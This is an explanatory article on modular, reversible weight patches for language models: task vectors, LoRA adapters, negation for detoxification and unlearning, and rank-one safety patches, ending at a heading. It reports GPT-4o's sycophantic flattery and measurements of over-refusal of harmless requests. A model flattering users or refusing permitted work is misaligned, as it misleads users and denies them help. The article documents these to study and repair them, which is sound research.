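# Task vectors and adapters as modular, reversible behavior patches

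## What a weight patch is

A weight patch is a stored change to the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. It is meant to be removable and to alter only one behavior, such as a habit of flattery or a tendency to answer requests for weapon instructions. Most research on weight patches concerns large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Researchers have made patches by subtracting one set of weights from another, computing an edit from a model's internal signals, training a small add-on beside the original weights, and merging a safer model back into a less safe one.

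### The situation that calls for a patch

Some faults are discovered only after a model is in use. Correcting the training data or training signal and retraining the model is a thorough fix, but it is slow and expensive. Vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year, according to *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025). In an early case described in *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

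Two later incidents at the same company show what operators do instead. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, late on a Sunday night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. The update had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the rollback removed them all. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

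OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier fault that left the company with a similar problem. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. Mentions of goblins and gremlins then spread to conversations where users hadn't selected that personality. By the time staff traced the cause, the next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training. They added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and published a command that users could run to remove it.

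A prompt instruction is easy to withdraw, but it doesn't change the weights that produce the unwanted behavior. Rolling back an update does change the weights, but it also discards everything else in the update. A weight patch is appealing because it might change the weights only as much as needed to fix the fault.

### The difference between two checkpoints

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at some moment. Fine-tuning trains a finished checkpoint further on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

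Because fine-tuning usually leaves the layout of the network alone, the checkpoints before and after are two lists of equal length, and anyone who holds both can subtract one from the other position by position. If a certain weight was 0.30 before and 0.34 after, the difference at that position is 0.04. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the full list of differences a task vector:

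τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ (theta) stands for all the weights of a model, and the base model is the one from which fine-tuning started. To apply the task vector, one multiplies it by a number and adds it to a model's weights:

θ_new = θ + λτ

The number λ (lambda) is the scaling coefficient. If θ is the base model, λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, λ = 0 changes nothing, and λ = 0.5 gives weights halfway between the two. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, which is called negation. The oldest recipe for a behavior patch uses negation to subtract what a model learned when it was trained to misbehave, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxic text. The formula doesn't determine the best value of λ, so they chose it by testing values on held-out data, meaning examples set aside for this purpose.

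The formula also allows θ to be a different model from the one that supplied the task vector, provided the architecture is the same. But a shared architecture doesn't guarantee that corresponding units have the same role, since the units of a layer can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. If two networks differ in this way, adding a task vector from one to the other applies its entries to unrelated units. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) therefore treats a shared starting checkpoint as the most important condition for combining weights. Models that descend from the same checkpoint keep their units in the same roles, and their weights tend to stay close together.

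Closeness matters because the distance between two models limits how much worse their average can be. According to the survey, the averaged model's loss (its training error) exceeds the mean loss of the two originals by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change and the last factor is the squared distance between the originals. This bound is somewhat reassuring for λ = 0.5, which is exactly such an average. It doesn't apply to negation, because a negative λ extrapolates past one of the two models, so whether the result still works has to be tested by experiment.

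*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) still starts from this definition, but seeks the same kind of vector without fine-tuning. The practical drawback is that a task vector in its plain form is as large as the model, because it has one entry for every weight. Adding the vector to the model does not increase the compute needed to run it.

### LoRA: the change as two thin matrices

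Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, deals with the bulk. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it at Microsoft to avoid storing a complete copy of a model for every task. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers, and a layer does its work by multiplying an input vector x by a matrix W. LoRA freezes W, so that training cannot alter it, and adds a second path beside it:

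h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank, r, is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those into d numbers, the same size as W's output. Hu and colleagues set B to zero at the start, so the add-on has no effect before training. They also multiply its output by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune the training settings when r changes.

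A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B hold 8 × 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 together, about 0.4% of the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices at rank 4, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with about 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

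An add-on this small can work only if a few directions capture most of the change that fine-tuning makes. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that this is the case, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two was enough for their tasks, compared with a full rank of 12,288. Those tasks were ordinary, such as turning questions into database queries and summarizing conversations, so the results aren't evidence that a rank this low is enough to fix harmful behavior.

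The product BA has the same shape as W, so one can also add it to W and store the single matrix W + BA. A LoRA adapter can therefore be seen as a compact task vector, and λ applies to it as before. Keeping the adapter separate takes some extra computation, which merging it into W avoids. Subtracting BA from the merged matrix recovers W, apart from rounding.

Arif and colleagues patch a model without changing its weights. They train a prefix of fifty artificial tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and place it in front of every input. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this adds 0.003% to the parameter count. They report safety gains comparable to those of LoRA adapters about 200 times the size. If that held generally, there would be less reason to change weights. But they also say that adapters can achieve larger gains because, unlike a prefix at the input, they change the model's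 internal representations.

### A worked example

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). For the input x = (1, 2), the first output is 2×1 + 0×2 = 2 and the second is 0×1 + 1×2 = 2, so the unpatched layer gives (2, 2).

A rank-1 patch to W could have the single row (0, 0.5) as A and the single column (1, 0) as B. A turns the input into one number, 0×1 + 0.5×2 = 1, and B turns that number into the vector (1, 0). Adding this vector to the unpatched output gives (3, 2). Multiplying B by A gives the patch as a full matrix with the rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), and adding that matrix to W gives the same output.

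| Patch strength λ | Rows of the matrix in use | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, before patching | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) and (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.25) and (0, 1) | (2.5, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 0, after removal | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

In the last column, the patch does nothing to the input (1, 0) at any strength, because A responds only to the second coordinate. A perfect behavior patch would work this way. Harmful requests would have a nonzero second coordinate, and all other inputs would have a zero there. Real inputs don't separate this cleanly across thousands of coordinates and dozens of layers, so a patch that lowers one behavior will usually disturb others by an amount that has to be measured.

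### Three measurements

The main result reported for safety patches is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, often in disguised forms known as jailbreaks, that a model complies with. The judge of compliance may be a person, a second language model or a crude search for certain phrases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates are often not comparable between studies, because the requests and judges differ and some studies count a single attempt while others take the best of many. A fall from 40% to 5% within one experiment is therefore informative, but the difference between 5% in one paper and 10% in another may mean nothing.

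Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. In one example, Meta's Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. Across the 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. The over-refusal rates held up when Al Hasan and Biswas changed the judge, but the harmful compliance rates changed substantially.

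A control task tests behavior that the patch should leave unchanged. Ilharco and colleagues used general image recognition as the control when they made a model forget a narrower classification task. For text, they checked how well the patched model still predicted encyclopedia articles.

Used alone, any of these measurements can make a bad patch look good. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. So does a model that produces only gibberish, and it may not count as over-refusing either, because gibberish isn't a refusal. Only the control tasks detect that failure, but a patch with no effect passes them perfectly.

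Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, ran into the problem when they retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples alone. The attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks fell from 18.3% to 0.05%, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 54.5 to 9.3. Random guessing among four options would score about 25, so the low score probably reflects unanswered questions rather than lost knowledge. When Mou and colleagues read the outputs of models trained this way, they found frequent refusals of benign instructions. The same model's score on a programming test fell only from 68.6 to 66.3, so the damage would have seemed slight if they had used that test alone.

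### What the comparison with software requires

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. It acknowledges that a patch can accidentally alter security settings and create a new vulnerability while fixing an old one, and that administrators sometimes have to uninstall a patch or restore a backup. Holding weight patches to a higher standard would be unfair.

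Faults are harder to locate in a trained model than in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a software flaw with what Lohn and Hoffman call a "relatively simple and localized change to the code". A trained model is shaped by data and rarely has one faulty line, so a weight patch may have to change millions of weights that also serve other purposes.

A patch counts as modular only if it changes its target behavior without affecting the control tasks, so being a separate file is not enough. It must also keep doing this when other patches are present, which is doubtful wherever two patches interfere. Software vendors can send the same update to every customer, but many customers fine-tune their models, so a modular weight patch would ideally work despite fine-tuning.

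Reversibility has a stricter definition. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, separates changes that overwrite a model's weights from changes that live in a detachable component. Detaching the component brings back the original exactly. Overwritten weights offer no general way back unless somebody kept a copy. Konduru scores recovery as

RF = 1 − D(original, recovered) / D(original, adapted)

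where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The pessimistic half of the argument applies less to weight patches than it may seem to, because a stored patch is itself a record of the change: whoever has the patch can subtract it, even from weights it has overwritten. The trouble starts when the file goes missing, or when further training on top of the patch means that subtracting it no longer leads back to any model that existed before.

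An operator with several patches installed would want to be able to remove one and keep the rest, which OpenAI could not do with its bundled GPT-4o update. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026), each factual correction to a model has its own key. Deleting a key restored the model's original, wrong answer, while the corrections whose keys remained kept working. Single-fact corrections are a favorable case, though, because each affects only a few inputs, whereas a change to how readily a model refuses affects many.

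Researchers can check by arithmetic whether removing a patch has restored the original weights. They need experiments to test whether the patch changed only what it should have, including when it is combined with other patches or under attack. Most of these experiments have used open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the largest deployed systems.

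## Subtracting a task vector to suppress a behavior

Ilharco and colleagues introduced patching by negation, which involves training a copy of the model to behave worse and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. This is useful in the common situation where an operator has many examples of what went wrong but few of what the model should have done instead.

### The recipe

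The steps below use their experiment on toxic text as the example.

1. Collect examples of the behavior. Ilharco and colleagues used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity scores from 0 to 1, and kept the comments that scored above 0.8.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the examples. They took GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with under a billion weights, and trained it to predict the toxic comments word by word, going through the set five times.
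3. Compute the copy's task vector, τ.
4. Subtract a multiple of it from the original model: θ_new = θ_base − λτ. With the minus sign written out like this, λ is a positive number.
5. Choose λ on held-out data. They tried eleven values from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one that raised the model's perplexity on encyclopedia articles by no more than 0.5.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely next words.

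Fine-tuning takes the most compute, but it may not need to run for long. In image experiments, the same team found that the task vector settles into its final direction early, and that adding vectors saved after a few hundred training steps worked about as well as adding the final ones. They also advise against high learning rates (large weight updates), which hurt the combined models more than the individual fine-tuned models.

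Negation also works with LoRA adapters, but only one of the adapter's two matrices should have its sign flipped. The adapter's change to the weights is the product BA, so flipping both signs has no effect, since (−B)(−A) = BA. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023) repeats the GPT-2 Large experiment with small add-on modules, including LoRA, and reports that negating them gives lower toxicity and better perplexity than negating a full task vector.

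### The toxicity experiment and its controls

To measure the result, Ilharco and colleagues had each model write 1,000 texts that began with "I don't care if this is controversial", then used the Detoxify classifier to count the toxic ones.

| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
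| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0% | over 10 billion |

Perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, but this tells us little about how much negation harms the model in general, because λ was chosen to allow exactly that increase. The finding is that, within this limit, negation produced 40 fewer toxic texts per thousand. A random vector, scaled to match the task vector layer by layer, changed neither perplexity nor the number of toxic texts, so the reduction depends on the direction of the change and not just on disturbing GPT-2's weights.

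Fine-tuning on comments with toxicity below 0.2, the obvious alternative, did worse than subtraction on both measures. Gradient ascent, which reverses training to make the model worse at predicting toxic comments, eliminated toxic texts but left the model producing gibberish. The classifier still gave that output an average toxicity score of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for ordinary GPT-2 output, so its scores mean little for incoherent text.

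Creating the task vector involves training a model to imitate toxic comments, which reduces an error that can't fall below zero, so the training settles down. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point because it increases the error, which has no upper limit. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) likewise attributes the task vector method's lower risk of overshooting to its convergence.

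The effect was weaker in smaller models. Toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, where the random vector alone gave 3.2%. With 1,000 texts per model, the gap between 2.5% and 3.2% is seven texts, which could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear whether this trend continues into much larger models, because results from other model families are mixed. *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a different detoxification method, includes negation as a baseline on three models with about 7 billion weights. Negation outperformed a rival method called DExperts on OPT-6.7B but did worse than it on LLaMA2-7B. On Falcon-7B, negation did worse than even a baseline built from ordinary GPT-2 samples. It also required a separate toxic copy and separate tuning for each model.

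### Making an image model forget

Ilharco and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. They fine-tuned a copy on each of eight tasks, such as recognizing car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and subtracted each vector separately. The control task was ImageNet, a general test with 1,000 categories. They chose the largest λ at which the model kept at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

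Subtracting a task vector from ViT-L/14, the largest of three CLIP versions, lowered average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector caused the same loss on ImageNet but left target accuracy at 60.9%. Gradient ascent lowered target accuracy to 3.9%, but it also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

The drop in accuracy varied widely around the average. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on SUN397, a test of recognizing scenes such as churches and towers, fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Removing the categories shared with ImageNet from the control test barely changed the results, although Ilharco and colleagues had suspected that this overlap made scenes and cars harder to forget.

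A more reliable pattern was that the more fine-tuning had improved accuracy on a task, the more subtracting the vector reduced it. The researchers suggest that when fine-tuning has little room to improve accuracy, the vector doesn't point clearly toward better performance, so reversing it doesn't point clearly toward worse performance. Recognizing celebrities' faces fits this pattern, since fine-tuning improved accuracy only slightly and subtracting the vector had little effect.

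Negation is weakest when the model already shows the behavior strongly, which limits its use as a patch because operators want one when a model already misbehaves. GPT-2 Large was a favorable case because only 4.8% of its texts were toxic and it had much left to learn from the toxic comments.

### What else the vector contains

Fine-tuning on toxic comments teaches a model more than toxicity. The model also learns the comments' short, informal style, their arguments about news and politics, and the conventions of comment threads, and it may get better at predicting English in general. The task vector includes all of these changes, so subtracting it removes some of each.

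Task vectors from related tasks share content. Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between their image vectors and found that most pairs were close to perpendicular, but the vectors for the three tasks that involve reading digits or signs pointed in noticeably similar directions. Adding the vector for handwritten digits also improved accuracy on photographed house numbers.

The task vector for a bad behavior also encodes some general ability, which limits how strongly one can subtract it. A single coefficient λ scales the whole vector, so the operator has to stop once the model starts losing general ability, even if much of the bad behavior remains. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) describes an early attempt to get around this by extracting the deficiency from a badly behaved "anti-expert" adapter and subtracting only that part.

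*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad et al., 2025) uses a pool of unrelated task vectors to find the part worth keeping. The algorithm works on one layer at a time, where each task vector is a matrix W_i.

First it finds the directions in which each W_i can change the layer's output, which are the columns of U_i in the singular value decomposition W_i = U_i Σ_i V_iᵀ. The matrix P_i = U_i U_iᵀ projects any vector onto these directions, keeping the part that lies along them and removing the rest.

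Next it multiplies the projections together. A direction shared by every task vector passes through all of them unchanged, so it is an eigenvector of the product with an eigenvalue of 1. For example, if a toxic vector pushes the output along directions 1 and 2, and a physics vector pushes it along directions 1 and 3, only direction 1 passes through both projections unchanged. Real directions never line up perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85. For two vectors, this means the directions are less than about 23 degrees apart.

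Finally it splits the toxic matrix W in two:

W_shared = P_shared W

W_unique = W − W_shared

Here P_shared is the projection onto the shared directions. The patch subtracts only W_unique.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B. They made one toxic vector from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, and another from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text from the internet. The pool contained public fine-tuned versions of the same model, including ones for physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. The four control tasks covered mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages.

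| Llama-2-7B version | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two control averages because each toxic vector produced a separate patch. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that plain negation fails to reduce toxicity effectively. That is true on ToxiGen, but on RealToxicityPrompts negation removed two-thirds of the toxicity. The stronger objection is that it lowered the reasoning test score from 39.0 to 30.1. They also claim 47% less toxicity on ToxiGen, but the drop is 47 percentage points, or 59% of the starting value.

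Plain negation may also have failed because Llama-2-7B already scored high on ToxiGen and had little left to learn from the toxic examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because the unique part of the vector came from the same fine-tuning and worked well. The full vector must therefore have contained a useful direction that the rest of it obscured.

The decomposition depends heavily on the pool. With only two chat models, the control scores fell fastest as the subtraction got stronger, and the full pool gave the best balance. A threshold that is too high leaves shared directions in the patch, and the control scores collapse. A threshold of 0.8 protects too much and leaves more toxicity behind.

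There are two reasons for caution. First, the split considers only where a change pushes the layer's output, not which inputs trigger the push, so "unique" means absent from this pool, not necessarily toxic. Second, the pool included two models whose makers describe them as uncensored. If those models had become more willing to write offensive text, the algorithm would classify that willingness as shared knowledge and preserve it.

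### Negation as unlearning

Negation can also target knowledge. Machine unlearning aims to make a model forget certain training examples, such as private information, as if it had never seen them. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the material to be forgotten until it overfits, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model.

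Unlearning is a much stricter test than toxicity because researchers can train another model without the unwanted examples and check whether the patched model matches it. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They trained small Llama 3.2 models on all 200 authors, then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

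The table gives averages over the three removal sizes for the model with 1 billion weights. Extraction strength measures how much of a memorized answer the model can still reproduce. Utility summarizes how well the model keeps the rest of its knowledge. NPO+ is the strongest training-based method in the comparison.

| Version | Extraction, authors to forget | Extraction, authors to keep | Utility |
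|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Trained without the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.244 | 0.199 |
| NPO+ | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.493 |
| Plain negation | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 |
| Negation with a weight for each parameter | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 |

Plain negation removed almost all of the model's knowledge of the unwanted fictional authors, but it also removed knowledge of most of the other fictional authors. Knowledge of real authors and world facts was largely preserved. Because the damage was concentrated on material that resembled the target, a distant control task such as encyclopedia text would miss it. For example, a patch against one kind of medical misinformation needs to be tested with control questions about medicine.

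Cai and colleagues traced the damage to individual parameters (weights). They looked at the 30 parameters that negation would increase most. For most of them, the change pointed in the direction that makes the model worse on the authors it should keep. Their remedy multiplies each entry of the task vector by its own number:

w = (|g_f| + ε) / (|g_f| + |g_r| + 2ε)

Here g_f and g_r measure how sensitive the error on the forgotten and retained examples is to that parameter, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The patch keeps about 75% of its entry for that parameter if the sensitivities are 3 and 1, and about 25% if they are 1 and 3. This weighting nearly doubled extraction for the retained authors, to 0.376, which is half the value for the model that never saw the forgotten authors. A single well-chosen λ also gave reasonable results, but small changes to λ changed the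 results a lot.

Other methods choose which entries to subtract in different ways. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes one that trains several copies of the model with different settings and subtracts only the entries whose signs agree in all of them. *MAAT* (2026) negates only the half of a LoRA adapter's rank dimensions most closely tied to the unwanted data, then trains the model further to repair what it lost. *Unmerge* (2026) treats the trained model's task vector as the sum of a "forget" part and a "retain" part, and learns the forget part so that what remains acts like a model trained only on the retained data. All of these methods need either extra copies of the model or examples of what to keep, which plain negation does not.

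According to the theory that *SoK* summarizes, negation should work when the forgotten task is irrelevant to the retained tasks or contradicts them. This fits the pattern across experiments, since toxic comments have little to do with encyclopedia articles, whereas fictional authors are a lot like one another. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* warns that task vectors limit the damage from a single removal, but that the losses accumulate when removal requests keep arriving.

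### Effects on demographic groups

A model patched to lower its average toxicity could still treat groups of people unequally. The closest evidence is in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025), although that work added vectors to classifiers rather than subtracting them from text generators.

Their main experiment used Llama-2-7B to detect hate speech in 6,898 short texts labeled by gender and race group. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each group's texts, added the resulting task vectors using a single λ, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned on all the texts. They measured the gap between groups in how often the classifier flags a text (the demographic parity difference) and the gap in its true and false positive rates (the equalized odds difference).

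Accuracy was similar for both approaches. Fairness improved in five of seven gender groups and three of eight race groups. In the gender experiment, accuracy peaked at λ = 0.2, but the fairness gaps narrowed above 0.3 while accuracy stayed competitive.

The team then added individual group vectors to the jointly trained model. Adding the vector for men narrowed the average gaps, but accuracy for women stayed comparatively low. Adding the vector for women improved accuracy on texts about trans women, but the fairness scores for men tended to worsen. Adding the vector for Native Americans kept overall accuracy steady but widened the gaps.

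Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the parity gap that shrinks to zero as each group's coefficient approaches 1. But the proof defines the balanced model using the average of the group vectors, while coefficients of 1 give their sum. The bound therefore doesn't follow as written, and the experiments are better evidence.

Subtracting a toxicity vector could make a model avoid talking about the groups that toxic comments mention, if the vector encodes those mentions along with the hostility. A toxicity classifier would score this avoidance as an improvement, and perplexity on encyclopedia articles might hardly change. An operator would have to test for it directly, for instance by asking the model harmless questions about each group.

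### Whether the opposite of worse is better

Negation rests on the assumption that if adding τ makes a model more toxic, subtracting it makes the model less toxic. For small changes, calculus gives some support. Let f be any score of the model's behavior, such as its toxicity or its error on a control task. Then

f(θ − λτ) ≈ f(θ) − λ(g·τ) + ½λ²(τᵀHτ)

where g is the slope of f at the current weights and H describes its curvature. The slope term changes sign when one subtracts the vector instead of adding it. The curvature term doesn't. So the assumption holds as long as the slope dominates, and it fails for scores where the slope is close to zero.

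Performance on control tasks is likely to worsen whether a task vector is added or subtracted, because training has already brought the model close to a minimum of its general error, where moving in either direction increases that error. Experiments by Ilharco and colleagues show this. In ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP version in their main comparison, fine-tuning lowered average ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 48.2%. Subtracting the vectors from the original model also lowered it, to 60.9%, whereas a simply reversible effect would have raised it. In GPT-2 Large, both adding and subtracting the vector raised perplexity.

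Subtraction lowered toxicity in every GPT-2 model tested, so the slope did dominate for toxicity. Those results don't establish what the model does instead, and the digit result is a reason for caution. A model that could no longer read digits would be right about 10% of the time by guessing among the ten, but the patched ViT-L/14 was right only 2.7% of the time. It probably still had information about the correct answer and steered away from it.

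The TOFU results suggest a similar problem in text. After plain negation, the models could no longer reproduce the facts about the authors, but a classifier still rated their answers as fluent. A fluent answer without the facts might admit ignorance or invent something, and the extraction score doesn't distinguish the two. That difference may be harmless for a patch against toxic language, but it would be the main thing to check for a patch against false medical advice. The same concern applies to later work that subtracts vectors for broad traits such as evil, hallucination and sycophancy.

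*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) directly compares moving away from bad behavior with moving toward good behavior. It applies negation to image models trained on corrupted data, and compares the corruption vector with the change that training on clean data produces. If one were the reverse of the other, the cosine of the angle between them would be −1. It was about −0.1, which means that only about 1% of the corruption vector's squared length lies along the clean-training direction. Unrelated directions among millions of weights would give a value much closer to zero, so the two changes are related, but only weakly. Both can repair a model, and they may well have different side effects.

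*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that one shared direction in a model's internal signals was not enough to describe toxicity across layers. A training objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one that targeted a separate direction in each of several layers reduced it by 6–24%. This isn't evidence against task vectors, which already have different entries in every layer, but it suggests that a recipe that works for one behavior should be tested again on the next.

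Ilharco and colleagues avoided relying on the opposite direction by training a copy of the model with gradient ascent, then moving the original only part of the way toward that copy. Gradient ascent on its own ruins the model. On the image tasks, the partial move gave a better trade-off between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than negation did, and they recommend it for models that already show the unwanted behavior strongly. The patch is still a stored difference scaled by λ, but λ now selects a point between two models that the operator can test.

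## Computing a patch from activations without training

Negation requires fine-tuning a second copy of the model to misbehave. Other methods use less compute because they only run the original model on example prompts and record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. A formula then converts these activations into a weight patch.

### Finding a direction

A language model represents each token as a long vector, and every layer adds to it before passing it on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the residual stream. Exceptions include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

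The usual way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, did this for refusals with 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They ran a chat model on all of them, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging cancels most of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the topic, and subtracting cancels what the two sets share, such as being instructions in English. Any systematic difference between the sets remains, even if unintended, so if the harmful prompts were also longer, the direction would partly encode length. Each layer gives its own direction, and Abu Shairah and colleagues kept the one that most increased refusals of harmful prompts while hardly changing the model's output probabilities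 on harmless ones.

Activation steering adds v to the residual stream while the model runs. It leaves the weights unchanged but, unlike a weight patch, requires the software to intervene every time the model produces a token. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that this complicates deployment, because fast inference systems expect a fixed sequence of computations.

### Folding the direction into the weights

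Suppose a matrix W writes to the residual stream, so that its output for an input z is Wz. As Glass and colleagues explain, W can't absorb a steering method that adds the same vector every time, because Wz depends on z and the added vector doesn't. But W can absorb a method that rescales the part of the output already lying along v. If v has length 1, that part is v(vᵀWz), and adding a fraction λ of it gives

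Wz + λv(vᵀWz) = (W + λvvᵀW)z

The patch is therefore ΔW = λv(vᵀW). This is a column v multiplied by a row vᵀW, so it has rank one, the smallest rank a nonzero change can have.

For example, let the matrix be the small layer from the introduction, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let v be (1, 0) and λ be 0.5. The input (1, 2) used to give (2, 2) and now gives (3, 2), because the patch adds half of the original output's first coordinate. The input (0, 2) still gives (0, 2), because the first coordinate of its output is zero and amplification can't create a feature that the matrix wasn't already writing.

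Glass and colleagues used this formula to get more concise responses from five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On prompts that asked for a very brief summary, the average response fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Setting λ to 1 in every layer had produced degenerate text in preliminary tests, so they tuned a separate strength for each layer.

Any rank-one patch has the form ΔW = λukᵀ and changes the output by λu(k·z). Sun and colleagues explain that u determines what the patch writes and k determines which inputs trigger it. If the patch may change the output only along v, then u must be v. For k, they looked for the row whose effect most closely tracks what the matrix already contributes along v. This is k = Wᵀv, which gives the amplification formula again.

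Abu Shairah and colleagues' patch, Rank-One Safety Injection, instead uses the average of W's rows as k, so k·z is the average of the coordinates of Wz. The formula doesn't guarantee that this number is positive, and when it is negative, the patch pushes away from the safety direction. The patch still raised refusals of harmful requests in all nine chat models they tested. In Yi-6B-Chat, refusals rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with harmless instructions fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, compliance with harmless instructions fell further, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

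The researchers also tried to patch the Dolphin models, which their makers had fine-tuned to ignore safety rules. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen version, a patch computed the usual way lowered refusals from 50.0% to 33.6%. The researchers then recorded the activations again with a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests. The new patch raised refusals to 86.0% in tests without the system prompt. Apparently, a model has to display a behavior during the recording for the difference of means to capture it.

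### Model Surgery, a forerunner

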